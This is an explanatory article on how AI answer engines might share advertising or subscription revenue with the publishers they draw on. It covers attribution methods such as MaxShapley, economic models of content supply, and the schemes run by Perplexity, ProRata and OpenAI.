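*MaxShapley*, first released in December 2025, presents a method that works on the finished answer without rewriting it. A language model breaks the answer into key points, each a single piece of information, and removes repeats. One test question was about the government position held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The answer's key points are that Shirley Temple played the part and that she served as Chief of Protocol of the United States.

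The model then scores every source on every key point. A source gets 1 if it contains all the information needed to support the point, 0.7 if it has most of it, 0.3 if it lacks key details, and 0 if it offers no support, even if it is about the same subject.

The value of a set of sources comes from the best score on each point:

value of a set = w₁ × (best score on point 1) + … + wₙ × (best score on point n)

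The weights w represent how important each point is, and they were all equal in the experiments. Sources with the same information compete to support a point, while sources with different information add to the total.

This makes the Shapley value easy to calculate one point at a time. Suppose three sources score 1, 0.7 and 0 on a point. The first two can both supply 0.7, so each gets 0.35. Only the first can supply the remaining 0.3, so it gets 0.65 in total, and the third gets 0. A source's share of the answer is the sum of its results over all the points, each multiplied by the point's weight. In the tent example, where the two points have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the same as in the exact calculation.

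With six sources and two key points, MaxShapley needs 12 scores from the model, whereas the exact method needs 63 answers and a score for each. A seventh source adds two scores for MaxShapley but roughly doubles the number of answers and scores the exact method needs. The shortcut depends on dividing the answer into separate points. If one page gives a tent's price in euros and another gives the exchange rate, neither fully supports the price in pounds, although together they do. *MaxShapley* acknowledges that a flat list of points may not be enough for answers that need intricate reasoning.

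### How accurate and expensive it is

The researchers tested MaxShapley on three collections of questions. HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and MS MARCO has messier web search material. They started with 30 questions from each collection and later increased the numbers to 100, 100 and 95. Each question came with six sources, and two people marked the relevant ones.

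The main measure of accuracy is the overlap between the sources people marked and those the method ranked highest, where 1 is a perfect match. In the 30-question test on MuSiQue, MaxShapley scored 0.76 and the exact Shapley value 0.83. MaxShapley used 6.2% as many tokens, the pieces of text that AI companies charge for, as the exact calculation. KernelSHAP, a general method for approximating Shapley values, needed eight times as many tokens as MaxShapley to reach 0.75. On MS MARCO, MaxShapley's ranking agreed only moderately with the exact one.

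These tests don't measure whether the payments would be right. If two sources are relevant, a method that splits the money 90 to 10 gets the same overlap score as one that splits it 60 to 40.

The exact Shapley value isn't a very reliable benchmark either, because it depends on a language model's scoring of each answer. In all ten runs, the model gave 0.3 to one answer about the memoirist Connie May Fowler and 1.0 to another that said the same thing in slightly different words. The second answer was based on a set of sources that included an extra, irrelevant one, so comparing the two would wrongly credit that source with 0.7 points.

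Even the cheaper method may cost too much for an ad-funded answer. *MaxShapley* estimates that attribution with a language model costs around $1 for 15 questions on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, or nearly 7 cents per question. If that figure is for the exact calculation and the MaxShapley method costs 7% as much, the method costs about half a cent per question, which equals all the advertising revenue per question in the ChatGPT estimate. Newer and smaller models can do the work for less.

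A platform could also calculate shares for only a sample of answers and scale up the payments, as Ye and Yoganarasimhan suggest. If it sampled one answer in a thousand, the cost would be negligible. But a small site that contributed to ten answers a month would have only a 1% chance of being paid that month, and the payment would be roughly a thousand times the usual fee for one answer. Payments would be correct on average but too irregular for most small publishers to plan around.

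*MaxShapley* notes that paying sources directly from ad revenue would require agreements with many sites. This is easier for a service with a limited number of sources, such as academic publishers. The paper also suggests giving sources the ad slot instead. This would fit more easily into the existing advertising system, but their ads may work less well there than on their own pages. A third option is an auction in which advertisers bid to influence the answer itself, with attribution scores adjusting their bids, but that would pay for advertisers' influence, not for ordinary publishers' work.

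### Paying for facts instead of pages

All of these methods use only the pages that the search retrieved. If twenty other sites carry the same finding as A but were not retrieved, they get nothing, and A looks harder to replace than it is.

The system in *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) instead breaks every article into individual facts and pieces of commentary as soon as it crawls the page. It merges those that mean the same thing and records which publishers carried each one, and when. The model writes its answer from these items and cites them, and the platform uses the records to look up which publishers to pay. A publisher can earn money even if the search didn't retrieve its article. Including each fact only once also cut the length of the model's input by 54%.

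Mobius and colleagues compare three ways to divide the money for a fact. One splits it equally among all the publishers that carried the fact, and another gives it all to the first to publish it. The third, which they call Completer, pays publishers for being indispensable to a complete answer. All three are Shapley values, but they define an answer's worth differently, so choosing the Shapley value doesn't settle who should get the money. If A published before B, the first-publisher rule gives A 3 cents, B nothing and C 2 cents. Under Completer, an incomplete answer is worth nothing, so a source earns only in the orders where it supplies the last missing piece. C does so in four of the six orders and gets 3.33 cents, while A and B get 0.83 each.

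They tried the rules on 1,974 real search queries about the conflict between Iran and the United States in June 2026. On average, 22.4 publishers had carried each item the model cited. If 22 publishers had carried the finding about the tent, an equal split of its 3 cents would give each 0.14 cents.

| | Retrieved pages only | All indexed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers per cited item | 1.23 | 22.4 |
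| Items with a single publisher | 86.2% | 27.2% |
| Share paid to established newsrooms, equal split | 53.75% | 41.87% |
| Share paid to established newsrooms, first publisher | 53.4 to 54.1% | 46.3 to 49.6% |

Among the retrieved pages alone, most facts seemed to have a single source, so the choice of rule made almost no difference. The choice mattered once the whole index was included. This is a serious problem for MaxShapley and Cluster Shapley, which can be perfectly accurate about the retrieved pages and still miss most of the duplication in the index.

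The evidence comes from one widely covered news story, so a typical fact about tents probably has fewer than 22 publishers. On the other hand, the index included only pages that the search had returned for at least one query, so it must have missed some copies. Several of the researchers also work for Microsoft, which runs its own content marketplace.

### Copied reporting

The first-publisher rule appeals to newsrooms that break stories, because sites that repeat the news get nothing. In the experiment, one established outlet's share of the revenue rose from 0.62% under an equal split to 4.70% under this rule. However, 35% of the publishers with at least one cited item would earn nothing, which gives them little reason to take part.

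The rule also needs reliable publication times. Only a third of the pages from established newsrooms had an exact time, compared with 58% of other pages. Many pages had only a date, which the system stored as midnight, so they could appear hours older than they were. One specialized information site ranked 95th under the equal split and 4th under the first-publisher rule. Mobius and colleagues don't believe it broke those stories and attribute the result to its timestamps. A dishonest publisher could get the same advantage by backdating its articles.

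Even a correct timestamp only shows who published first. Two reporters may independently discover the same thing an hour apart, or one site may copy another's work within a minute. The index can't distinguish these cases. It also misses any original that the platform never crawled, such as a report behind a paywall.

A model can also cite the wrong site. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* that a model might cite a page that itself cites the original. They add that music and film services can pay for every use of a work because they know when it is used, whereas it is harder to tell whether an AI answer used a given page.

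### Citations added afterwards and knowledge from training

The retrieval system in *MegaMem* (2026) adds sources only after the answer is written, using a separate module to check which retrieved documents support it. Without this module, the answers were just as good, but the average number of documents reported rose from 2.31 to 5. If 5 cents were split equally among the sources, one listed in both cases would get about 2.2 cents with the module and 1 cent without it. A publisher's payment could therefore double because of a software change that doesn't affect the quality of the answers.

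A supporting page also isn't necessarily where the model got its information. If the page was in the training data, the model may be writing from memory, and Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) note in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that the result can look exactly the same as text drawn from the page. They compare the model's internal activity with and without the page in its input. This can reveal whether the model saw the page in training, but not which source it used for a particular answer.

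Asking the model where an answer came from isn't safe either. The model might consult a trace left over from writing the answer, or it might just judge whether the answer fits with what it knows. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) tests these possibilities by altering the model's stored working data after it has answered and then asking about the source. Some alterations changed which source the model drew on, so the stored data does seem to carry information about sources, though far less than a payment record would need.

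The attribution rules can divide revenue differently when the model already knows what a page says. Suppose it learned in training that the tent stays dry. It can then write the 6-point part of the answer without any pages, so removing A and B does not change the score. Leave-one-out and the exact Shapley value would both give A and B 0 points and C 4. MaxShapley would still pay A and B, because it only checks whether their pages support the key point. The exact Shapley value more accurately reflects what the retrieved pages contributed, but it would let a platform avoid paying for a page by training on it first.

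Researchers often test attribution methods by removing the passages that a method ranked highest and measuring how much the probability of the original response falls, as *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) explains. If the model would have given that response without those passages, the test will detect little change.

### Content made to win payment

Besides republishing a page on several websites, publishers can increase their payments by padding their articles under a rule that pays by the byte. Under Completer, they can earn more by making a common fact look unique. If A's owner words the finding so oddly that the system fails to match it with B's version, and the model cites the odd version, A becomes indispensable. Mobius and colleagues consider Completer too fragile to recommend, partly for this reason.

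They argue that merging duplicates makes copying unprofitable, because a fact earns the same amount however many documents carry it. This stops a publisher from gaining by posting the same story ten times on one site. But their system identifies publishers by domain, so under an equal split a publisher could still earn a second share by posting the story on a second website. The first-publisher rule handles this better because later copies earn nothing.

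Invented facts are harder to deal with. The index records that a publisher made a claim but doesn't check whether it is true, and none of the three rules depends on accuracy. If the model cites a false claim that nobody else has published, its publisher would earn the full payment for that item. Mobius and colleagues point out that fabricated news is a tiny part of what people read, but nobody has yet been paid per fact, and such payments could encourage more fabrication.

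Language models also tend to favor text written by language models. *MaxShapley* warns that its scoring could therefore reward AI-generated pages over human work. The paper does not test how well the method resists deliberate manipulation.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan think gaming would be difficult because platforms keep their retrieval systems secret and publishers can't easily see what worked. But search engines have also kept their ranking methods secret for years, and an industry still earns money by influencing search rankings.

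### Checking a payment from outside

Secrecy also makes it hard for an honest publisher to check its payment. The publisher can't see the text the model received or rerun the platform's model, and the same question may produce a different answer the next time. If A's payment falls from 1.5 cents to 1 cent, its owner can't tell whether a new competitor appeared, the model changed, or the platform made a mistake. ProRata, which already divides revenue among an answer's sources, uses a proprietary method that outsiders can't examine.

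Mobius and colleagues would let publishers inspect the index to see which facts the system had extracted from their articles, and who else carried each one and when. Publishers could dispute any errors. This would settle some arguments, but publishers would still have to trust the platform about how often it used each fact and how much the ads earned.

The citations might not be reliable either. Mobius and colleagues cite a 2023 study of generative search engines in which the cited sources fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. They suggest calculating payments with the index and using methods like leave-one-out to check that the model used the sources it cited. An independent auditor could run these checks on a random sample of answers if the platform kept the original inputs and gave the auditor access to the model.

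## How a revenue share changes what gets written

The estimates so far treat the supply of web pages as fixed, but publishers decide what to write partly by what it earns. If AI answers take their visits and they receive no payment, some publishers will write less, and the answers will have less to draw on. Sadeddine and colleagues warn that this could cause both the web and the language models that depend on it to collapse. Sharing revenue is therefore in a platform's own interest, though less so if it has rivals, because they can use the same pages without paying.

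### When a platform gains by sharing

*Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models a platform that hosts people's work and also uses it to generate AI content. The platform first announces what fraction of its AI revenue it will give to creators. Each creator then chooses the quality of their work and whether to let the AI use it. Users divide their attention between human and AI content in proportion to quality, and the AI improves as creators share more. Creators maximize their income minus the cost of their work, and the platform maximizes the AI revenue it keeps.

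Sharing brings a creator a payment but also strengthens a competitor. It is worthwhile if the revenue share is above

threshold = creator's quality / (quality of all human work + quality of the AI without this creator)

Suppose there are 100 equal creators, and the AI gains three units of quality from every unit of content quality they share with it. If the other 99 join, the last one will join for any revenue share above 0.25%. A creator responsible for half the total quality would hold out for 20%. Each creator who joins also lowers the threshold for the rest, because the AI then competes strongly with them whether or not they join. A platform with many small creators can therefore get everyone's consent cheaply.

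A low revenue share gives creators less reason to do good work. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that total quality rises with the share, at least when all creators have the same costs.

In a simplified version of the model, a publisher's first article costs it $1, the second $2, and so on. Each article brings in $100 of advertising revenue, $75 to the platform through its AI answers and $25 to the publisher through its own site. Without a revenue share, the publisher stops at 25 articles, because the next one would cost $26 and earn it $25.

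| Revenue share | Articles | Platform keeps | Publisher's profit | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | $1,875 | $300 | $2,175 |
| One third | 50 | $2,500 | $1,225 | $3,725 |
| Two thirds | 75 | $1,875 | $2,775 | $4,650 |
| 100% | 100 | $0 | $4,950 | $4,950 |

The platform does best by sharing a third of the advertising revenue. It keeps less from each article, but twice as many get written. A higher share would be better for readers, for publishers, and for the two companies taken together. If the platform had to pay for generating its answers, the best share would be below 100% but still above what the platform chooses.

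If the AI answers took only $50 of each $100, the platform would earn the most by sharing nothing. In this example, the platform shares voluntarily only when its answers earn more from an article than the publisher's own site does.

By the earlier estimates, 1,000 searches with an AI Overview earn Google $14.40, and the remaining visits earn a news site about $7.80. With those figures, the platform in the example would share 23%, less than the 36% needed to replace the site's lost income.

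Even 23% is probably too high, because the example assumes that the audience grows in proportion to the number of articles. People would still search Google if newspapers published half as much. Keinan and Ben-Porat give a formula that allows for this. If doubling the content raises the audience by only 41%, the platform's best share in the first example drops from a third to about zero.

### Why rivals pay less

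Keinan and Ben-Porat model only one platform. If three equal platforms instead divided the AI revenue in the example, each would earn $25 per article before sharing.

If none of the three platforms shares its revenue, the publisher writes 25 articles and each platform earns $625. If all three share a third, the publisher writes 50 and each platform keeps $833. But if only one shares a third, the publisher earns $33.33 per article and writes 33. The platform that pays keeps $550, while the other two earn $825 each. Each platform does better by not paying, whatever the others do, so none of them shares and each earns $625. With only two platforms, each would share about 11%.

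Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, finds the same problem in a model of search engines and websites. Each engine chooses how much of a page's value to keep and how much to return to the publisher as visits. Publishers then decide whether to stay open to the engines' crawlers, and those that stay open spend their income on new pages. Each engine maximizes its long-run average payoff, which depends on how much it keeps and how many good pages are left.

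The best publishers leave the open web first, because subscriptions and licenses pay more for better work while the cost of leaving is the same for everyone. If the AI engines keep too much of the advertising revenue, publishers no longer produce enough new pages to replace those that go out of date, and the open web shrinks to nothing. In Peyronnet's numerical example, this happens when the engines keep about 74%.

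| Number of engines | Share of value they keep | Usable pages, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 63% |
| 2 | 62% | 52% |
| 5 | 69% | 36% |
| 6 to 17 | 70% | 33% |
| 50 | 72% | about 14% |

The last column follows from Peyronnet's formula for the size of the web. Peyronnet chose the inputs to illustrate the theory, so the exact percentages mean little, but the pattern is more informative. A modest rise in what the engines keep removes a large part of the web.

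Users and engines together do best when engines keep no more of the advertising revenue than a single engine would choose to keep, and less if people still benefit from visiting websites. A decline in publishing would not show up early in user satisfaction, because people prefer direct answers as long as the pages behind them exist. Agarwal and Sen's two-week experiment was also too short to detect a slow decline in what publishers write.

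Peyronnet concludes that paying publishers is not enough when several engines compete. Payments can keep publishers writing, but each engine still gains by taking more of the value that the others preserve. The engines would also have to limit what they keep, for example by committing to send publishers a minimum number of visits.

### Publishers with little power to refuse

Creators in Keinan and Ben-Porat's model lose only the payment when they withhold their work from the AI. Publishers on the open web can also lose visits. Zhao and Berman studied 30 large newspaper sites, about three quarters of which blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. Blocking AI crawlers reduced a site's visits by about 7% over the next six weeks. One likely reason is that chatbots mentioned the blocking sites less, so fewer people thought of visiting them. The estimate becomes too uncertain to distinguish from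 zero after about 20 weeks, and smaller publishers showed no clear loss.

A stronger right to refuse might not solve the problem either. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which one AI company sets the prices it will pay for training material, and creators then decide how much effort to put in. Even if creators own their work and can refuse to sell, the company pays too little to draw out the effort that would be best for society. The shortfall is greatest for original work, because the company prefers material representative of what many people produce. The paper proposes an intermediary that would bargain for all creators and pay each according to their contribution, but this assumes that the intermediary knows what each contribution is worth.

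Paying for consent can also backfire. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026), a marketplace first sets prices for human and AI content. Creators then decide whether to sell there and whether to let the AI train on their work in return for a share of the AI's revenue. These payments can displace more human creators than if the marketplace kept all the AI revenue, probably because they lead creators to help build a product that competes with them.

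Keinan and Ben-Porat also assume that the platform pays creators in exact proportion to what they contribute. In practice, several publishers may report the same facts, as Mobius and colleagues found for one heavily covered news story. If the publisher in the first example had to split its payment equally with 21 others, a one-third revenue share would add only $1.14 per article instead of $25, and the publisher would write 26 articles instead of 50. Even a 100% share would raise that only to 28, because most of the money would go to sites that repeated the story.

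### Paying for work that AI could imitate

A revenue share might also encourage people to fill the web with AI-generated pages. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) studies a platform that cannot tell AI-generated content from human work. Creators can make something by hand at a cost or generate it for free, but the AI makes too much of some kinds of content and too little of others. Before creators choose between the two, the platform announces a fixed bonus for any item whose revenue reaches a threshold.

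The bonus mostly rewards the kinds of work that the AI undersupplies, since each item of that kind has less competition and earns more. The bonus also raises the platform's revenue by bringing the content closer to what the audience wants. But the platform maximizes profit, so it pays the bonus only as long as the extra revenue exceeds the cost.

In one example, half the audience wants niche content. If AI alone would supply less than about 28.5% of what this half wants, some people keep working by hand without a bonus. Above that level, everyone switches to AI unless the platform pays a bonus large enough to keep some of them working by hand. No bonus, however large, eliminates AI content entirely.

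Payment isn't profitable in every model. Chaimanowong cites Luo, Manzoor and Yang (2025), who found that a platform earned most by paying creators nothing. In Chaimanowong's own model, AI and human content are equally good, but an AI system can't replace a reporter who has to attend a court hearing. A revenue-based bonus might not reward that reporter, because a valuable story may not attract many ads.

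### Ad auctions that leave publishers out

Economists and computer scientists have also modeled how to sell ads inside AI-generated text, but publishers rarely appear in these models. In *Position Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (2025), advertisers bid according to what a click is worth to them. The auctioneer then assigns the slots and sets the order of the content. The sources of that content are not players and receive nothing.

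*LLM-Auction* (2025) divides earlier designs into two groups. Some choose the ads before the model writes. Others have the model write several versions with different ads and then use an auction to pick one, which takes more computing time as the number of advertisers grows.

*Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) describes a platform that retrieves unpaid material, such as Wikipedia pages, and counts its value when setting the minimum price for an ad. The platform runs a separate auction for each segment of the answer and tries to maximize its revenue while giving advertisers a reason to bid honestly. It includes an ad only if the ad improves the result overall.

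This protects readers from bad ads, but the better the free page is, the harder it is for an ad to qualify. Under a revenue share, a very good source could therefore reduce the advertising revenue its publisher was supposed to share in.

### Signs that supply is shrinking

The clearest falls in output are on sites where people write for free. On Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, new questions fell from 108,563 in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to 25,566 in December 2024. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) reports this 76.5% fall but argues that AI sped up an existing decline. Part of its evidence is that the site's owner laid off 28% of its staff in October 2023, but that was almost a year after ChatGPT's release. The closure of Yahoo Answers in 2021 is a better example of a decline that AI didn't cause.

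According to *Good Question!* (2026), Reddit's programming communities, which have stronger social ties, had no comparable drop. Photographers on the photo site Unsplash uploaded less and were more likely to leave after their pictures became part of an AI training dataset. Contributors to Stack Overflow and Reddit earn nothing from the ads, so a revenue share paid to the site's owner would not directly give them a reason to write more.

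The 76.5% drop in Stack Overflow questions may overstate how much knowledge the site has lost, if most of the missing questions were ones a chatbot could answer. Peyronnet cites a 2024 model by Gans in which AI takes over the easy tasks and training on people's contributions can raise overall quality.

Commercial news publishers had not obviously cut back before AI Overviews arrived. Zhao and Berman found that editorial jobs made up a growing share of publishers' job postings up to May 2024. Publishers didn't produce text any faster, but interactive elements on their pages increased by 68% relative to retail sites. This fits Peyronnet's prediction that publishers will move to formats that are harder for an AI answer to replace.

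More recent news is worse. In October 2026, *Fresh redundancies at Future as tech brands hurt by AI Overviews* (Tobitt, 2026) reported new job cuts at the British publisher Future. The UK audience of its technology site Tom's Guide was 55% smaller than before AI Overviews launched. In December, Business Insider said it would cut about a quarter of its staff as AI answers reduced its search traffic, according to *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff* (Stanciuc, 2026).

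The number of articles may not fall in proportion to these staff cuts. Business Insider is also shifting to rely more on individual journalists, and its search traffic had begun to fall before Google launched AI Overviews. A revenue share would probably have softened these losses, but it would preserve reporting only if publishers spent the money on reporters.

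## Revenue shares offered by answer engines

The answer engine Perplexity began sharing advertising revenue with publishers in late 2024 but had dropped its ads by February 2026. A smaller company, ProRata, promises publishers half of the ad revenue from its answers. OpenAI earns far more from advertising than Perplexity ever did and has no plan to share it.

| Scheme | Money shared | Publishers' share | What earns a payment | State in late 2026 |
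|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, advertising | Ads beside an answer | Reportedly up to 25% | A citation | Perplexity no longer sells ads |
| Perplexity, Comet Plus | Subscription fees | 80% | A visit, a citation or use by an AI assistant | Some assistant features now cost extra |
| ProRata | Ads beside an answer | 50% | A contribution to the answer | Answer boxes on publishers' own sites |
| OpenAI | None | None | Nothing | No plan to share ad revenue |

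### How Perplexity divided its ad revenue

Perplexity announced its publisher program in July 2024, before it had sold any ads. Its chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, expected advertising to become the company's main source of revenue, according to Digiday's *Perplexity’s new rev-share publisher program is live*. The first partners included Time, Der Spiegel, Fortune and Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com. Automattic's chief executive called the offer "a much better revenue split than Google, which is zero", according to Search Engine Land. Forbes turned it down, saying the terms significantly undervalued its journalism.

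The ads were follow-up questions. Perplexity lists related questions under each answer, and a brand could pay to add its own. If the answer above the sponsored question cited a participating publisher, that publisher got a percentage of what the brand paid.

Perplexity paid publishers a percentage of ad revenue for each cited page, so a publisher with two pages among the sources earned twice as much as a publisher with one. Perplexity disclosed only that the rate could reach double digits and that it capped the total for each answer. Two publishing executives put the cap at 25%, according to Digiday's *How Perplexity calculates publishers’ share of ad revenue*.

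Suppose the rate was 10% per page and an answer with six sources earned 5 cents from its ad. If one of the six pages belonged to a participating publisher, that publisher would have received half a cent and Perplexity would have kept 4.5 cents. Three participating pages would have been due 30%, but the cap was 25%, so they would have shared 1.25 cents, or about 0.42 cents each. If all six pages had belonged to participants, each page would have earned about 0.21 cents.

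Like an equal split, this rule rewarded a publisher for dividing one article into two if Perplexity cited both. Sites outside the program earned nothing, however useful their pages were.

Some partners could also sell Perplexity's ad space to their own advertising clients. They would earn a share of the revenue whenever those clients' ads appeared, even beside answers that used none of the partners' articles. This share is a commission for selling ads, so a newspaper with a large sales team can earn it more easily than a one-person blog.

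More than a dozen publishers joined Perplexity's revenue-sharing program in December 2024, including the Los Angeles Times, The Independent and the American local newspaper group Lee Enterprises. Perplexity said they all had the same revenue share. Three publishing executives told Digiday they weren't sure this was true, and one of them was negotiating for better terms.

### What the ads paid

Perplexity's ads first appeared in November 2024, and by mid-December the company had begun paying out small amounts (Tobitt, 2024, *How AI search tool Perplexity is sharing ad revenue with publishers*). In August 2025, Jessica Chan, Perplexity's head of publisher partnerships, confirmed that checks had gone out but said the total was "not a humongous number yet" (Digiday, *How Perplexity’s new revenue model works*). When Digiday asked eight participants what they had earned, five declined to answer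 and two didn't reply (*Here are the hurdles to Perplexity’s pitch as the publisher-friendly LLM*).

Perplexity's ad revenue puts a rough upper limit on what publishers could have received from sharing it. A company spokesman said advertising made up less than 0.01% of its "nine-figure revenues", according to Digiday's *When it comes to Perplexity’s ad business*. If those revenues were $200 million a year, the figure executives gave in early 2026, ads brought in less than $20,000 a year. A 25% share of that is less than $5,000 for all publishers combined. Even if Perplexity had split all its ad revenue among twenty publishers, they would have averaged less than $1,000 each.

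An article on the brokerage site Longport puts Perplexity's ad revenue at $20,000 for the fourth quarter of 2024. That is consistent with the spokesman's figure only if ad revenue fell afterwards or the spokesman was speaking loosely, but both figures are tiny. Search Engine Journal reported that the first six partners would get some cash in advance, so they may have received more than their share of the ad revenue. By comparison, one participant in Google's pilot earns more than $1 million a year, according to *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* (Rijo, 2026).

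Perplexity had enough users to pay publishers much more. It handled 780 million queries in May 2025. At $2 per 1,000 queries, Emarketer's 2026 estimate for ChatGPT, that volume would earn about $19 million a year, and a quarter of that would be $4.7 million. Advertisers might have paid less to reach Perplexity's smaller audience, but that wouldn't explain the gap between $19 million and $20,000.

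Perplexity sold very few ads, partly by choice. Its spokesman said it had accepted fewer than 0.5% of the advertisers who asked to buy ads, but ad executives told Digiday they had tried for months to get a meeting. Advertisers who did buy ads struggled to measure clicks or returns, according to EMARKETER's *Perplexity steps away from its advertising goals without measurable monetization results*.

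In October 2025, Chan said that Perplexity was not taking on new advertisers. Its head of advertising had already left, less than nine months after being hired. Goodwin's *Perplexity stops testing advertising* describes a Financial Times report from February 2026 that the company had phased out its ads. Executives worried that users would doubt the answers even if the ads were clearly labeled and did not influence what the answers said.

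The publishers' share was then worth nothing, although Perplexity still used web pages to write its answers. The company's revenue kept growing without ads. Sacra's *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork* estimates that it reached an annualized $500 million in April 2026, more than four times the figure a year earlier. A 1% share of total revenue would have given publishers $5 million a year, about a thousand times as much as 25% of ad revenue.

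### Comet Plus and subscription money

In August 2025, before the ads disappeared, Perplexity announced a second scheme, a $5-a-month subscription called Comet Plus. Comet is Perplexity's web browser, which has an AI assistant that can carry out tasks on websites. Publishers get 80% of the subscription revenue, and Perplexity keeps 20% to cover computing costs, according to Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025).

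Publishers can earn money in three ways: when someone visits their site in Comet, when a Comet search cites their content, and when the assistant uses their content to complete a task. If someone tells the assistant to compare tents and order the best one, the publisher of a tent review it uses could earn money even if nobody opens the review. Perplexity hasn't said publicly how it weighs a visit against a citation or a task. The weights matter because a publisher can already show its own ads to a visitor but gets nothing else from a citation or a task.

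Perplexity initially set aside $42.5 million. Part of that comes from fees for its Pro and Max plans, which cost more than Comet Plus and include it. Digiday suggests that publishers get 80% of the revenue from all three plans, whereas Axios reports that they get 80% of the revenue from Comet Plus only. Axios is probably right, because 80% of all subscription revenue would have been well over $100 million a year and left Perplexity very little to run its service.

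Each standalone Comet Plus subscriber provides $4 a month for publishers, or $48 a year. At the earlier estimate of 2.1 cents per visit to a news site, that replaces the revenue from about 190 visits a month. At their holiday peak, ChatGPT's ads brought in revenue at a rate of about $3 a year per weekly user, before any split. A subscription can therefore support publishers with far fewer users than advertising needs, if enough people are willing to pay.

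Filling the $42.5 million pool from Comet Plus alone would take about 885,000 people paying $5 a month for a year. A month after Comet's launch, Perplexity declined to say how many people used the browser, and it doesn't seem to have published what the scheme has paid since. Chan said publishers could make "millions" from it, but wouldn't say which ones had joined.

In September 2026, Perplexity began requiring paid credits for Comet's browser control, which lets the assistant operate web pages. Cubbins (2026), in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*, reports that the change angered people who already paid for Pro. If subscribers now use the assistant less, publishers will be paid for fewer tasks. The 80% rate doesn't protect publishers from this kind of decision, just as the 25% cap didn't protect them when the ads ended.

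### ProRata's answer boxes

ProRata's founder, Bill Gross, has been through a similar change in web advertising. In 1998, he launched GoTo, a search engine on which advertisers bid for keywords and paid only for clicks. Battelle (2025), in *AI Is Breaking The Internet. Can Bill Gross Fix It?*, recalls that the audience booed when Gross presented it. GoTo couldn't attract as many visitors as the big web portals, so it started supplying them with search ads. By 2002, its partners included Microsoft, AOL and Yahoo.

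ProRata similarly has its own answer engine, Gist, and also supplies answer boxes that publishers can put on their sites. In June 2026, five major publishers joined the rollout of an updated version with a new ad format, according to MediaPost's *5 Publishers Strengthen 'Q&A Economy' With Answer Engine, Ads* (2026). The box carries the publisher's own branding.

ProRata has said it will give 50% of an answer's advertising revenue to the publishers whose content appears in it. It divides this half according to its own estimate of how much each source contributed. If an ad earns 10 cents and ProRata attributes 60% of the answer to one site and 40% to another, the sites get 3 cents and 2 cents. Perplexity would have paid the two sites at most 2.5 cents in total, with the same amount for each page.

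This fits the definition of revenue share in a guide to AI payments from Prebid, which makes software for ad auctions. Under that definition, the AI product applies its own measure of each publisher's contribution (Rijo (2026), in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*).

An answer box on the publisher's own page makes the revenue much simpler to divide. If a reader asks the gardening site's box about tomato blight and the answer comes entirely from the site's own articles, the reader, the ad space and the content all belong to one publisher, as they do with AdSense. ProRata then has only one account to pay and doesn't need Shapley values to divide the revenue. The site's owner can also switch to a company that pays more, as with AdSense.

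The arrangement also resembles AdSense for Search, except that Google's 51% went to the host of the search box and ProRata's 50% is for the sources. When an answer draws only on the host's articles, the host is the only source, and the two schemes pay it almost the same share. When an answer draws on other sites, the host will want to be paid for bringing the reader, and the sources for their content. Paying the host 51 cents and the sources 50 cents would take more than the whole advertising dollar, leaving nothing to run the service.

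The box can earn money only from people who reach the site. If a news site with 100,000 search visitors a month loses a third of them to AI answers, it loses $700 a month at 2.1 cents a visit. If one in twenty of the remaining visitors types a question into the box, and every answer carries an ad at $25 per thousand views, the site's half of the ad revenue comes to about $42. To make up the $700, those remaining visitors would have to ask 56,000 questions a month, nearly one each.

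Some of those answers would also replace visits to other pages on the same site, and the ad views that come with them. In the earlier example, a page with three AdSense slots earned $10.20 per thousand views, not much less than the $12.50 the site would get from a thousand answers. An answer box may still be worth having if it keeps readers on the site or leads advertisers to pay more, but it earns more from the remaining audience, and most of the lost readers never see it.

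In 2024, Perplexity gave members of its publisher program free access to its technology for building answer engines on their own sites. Digiday reported that a couple of the first partners were soon close to finishing chatbots that answered readers' questions. A publisher that runs its own chatbot can keep selling ads around it even if the company supplying the technology stops selling ads.

### OpenAI's refusal

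At a news industry congress in Marseille in June 2026, Varun Shetty, OpenAI's vice president of media partnerships, was asked whether OpenAI was considering a revenue share for publishers whose content appears next to ads in ChatGPT. He answered, "Not at this point" (Tobitt, 2026, *OpenAI not planning to share advertising revenue with publishers*).

Shetty didn't give a reason for this answer, but had said in January that OpenAI hoped to send publishers traffic, then help them engage readers more deeply and possibly sell subscriptions (Arnould, 2026, *OpenAI's 2026*). ChatGPT might, for example, offer a subscription to someone who often reads a particular newspaper. In June, Shetty said that traffic was not the "core value" of ChatGPT search for publishers.

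Subscriptions could in principle replace a revenue share. If ChatGPT costs a news site $5.25 in ad revenue per 1,000 answers, the high estimate used earlier, one new subscription worth $100 would make up for the revenue lost to about 19,000 answers. Subscriptions would help a national newspaper much more than a recipe blog with nothing to sell.

OpenAI already pays some publishers through licenses. Shetty said that when OpenAI launched ChatGPT search, it looked for a few trusted publishers in each priority market, which leaves out most websites. An ad revenue share on standard terms, like those of AdSense, could reach many more websites without separate negotiations.

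Shetty also pointed out that publishers can leave ChatGPT search by blocking its crawler, which puts pressure on OpenAI to offer them enough to stay. But publishers also have a reason to stay, since Zhao and Berman found that large newspaper sites lost visits after blocking AI crawlers.

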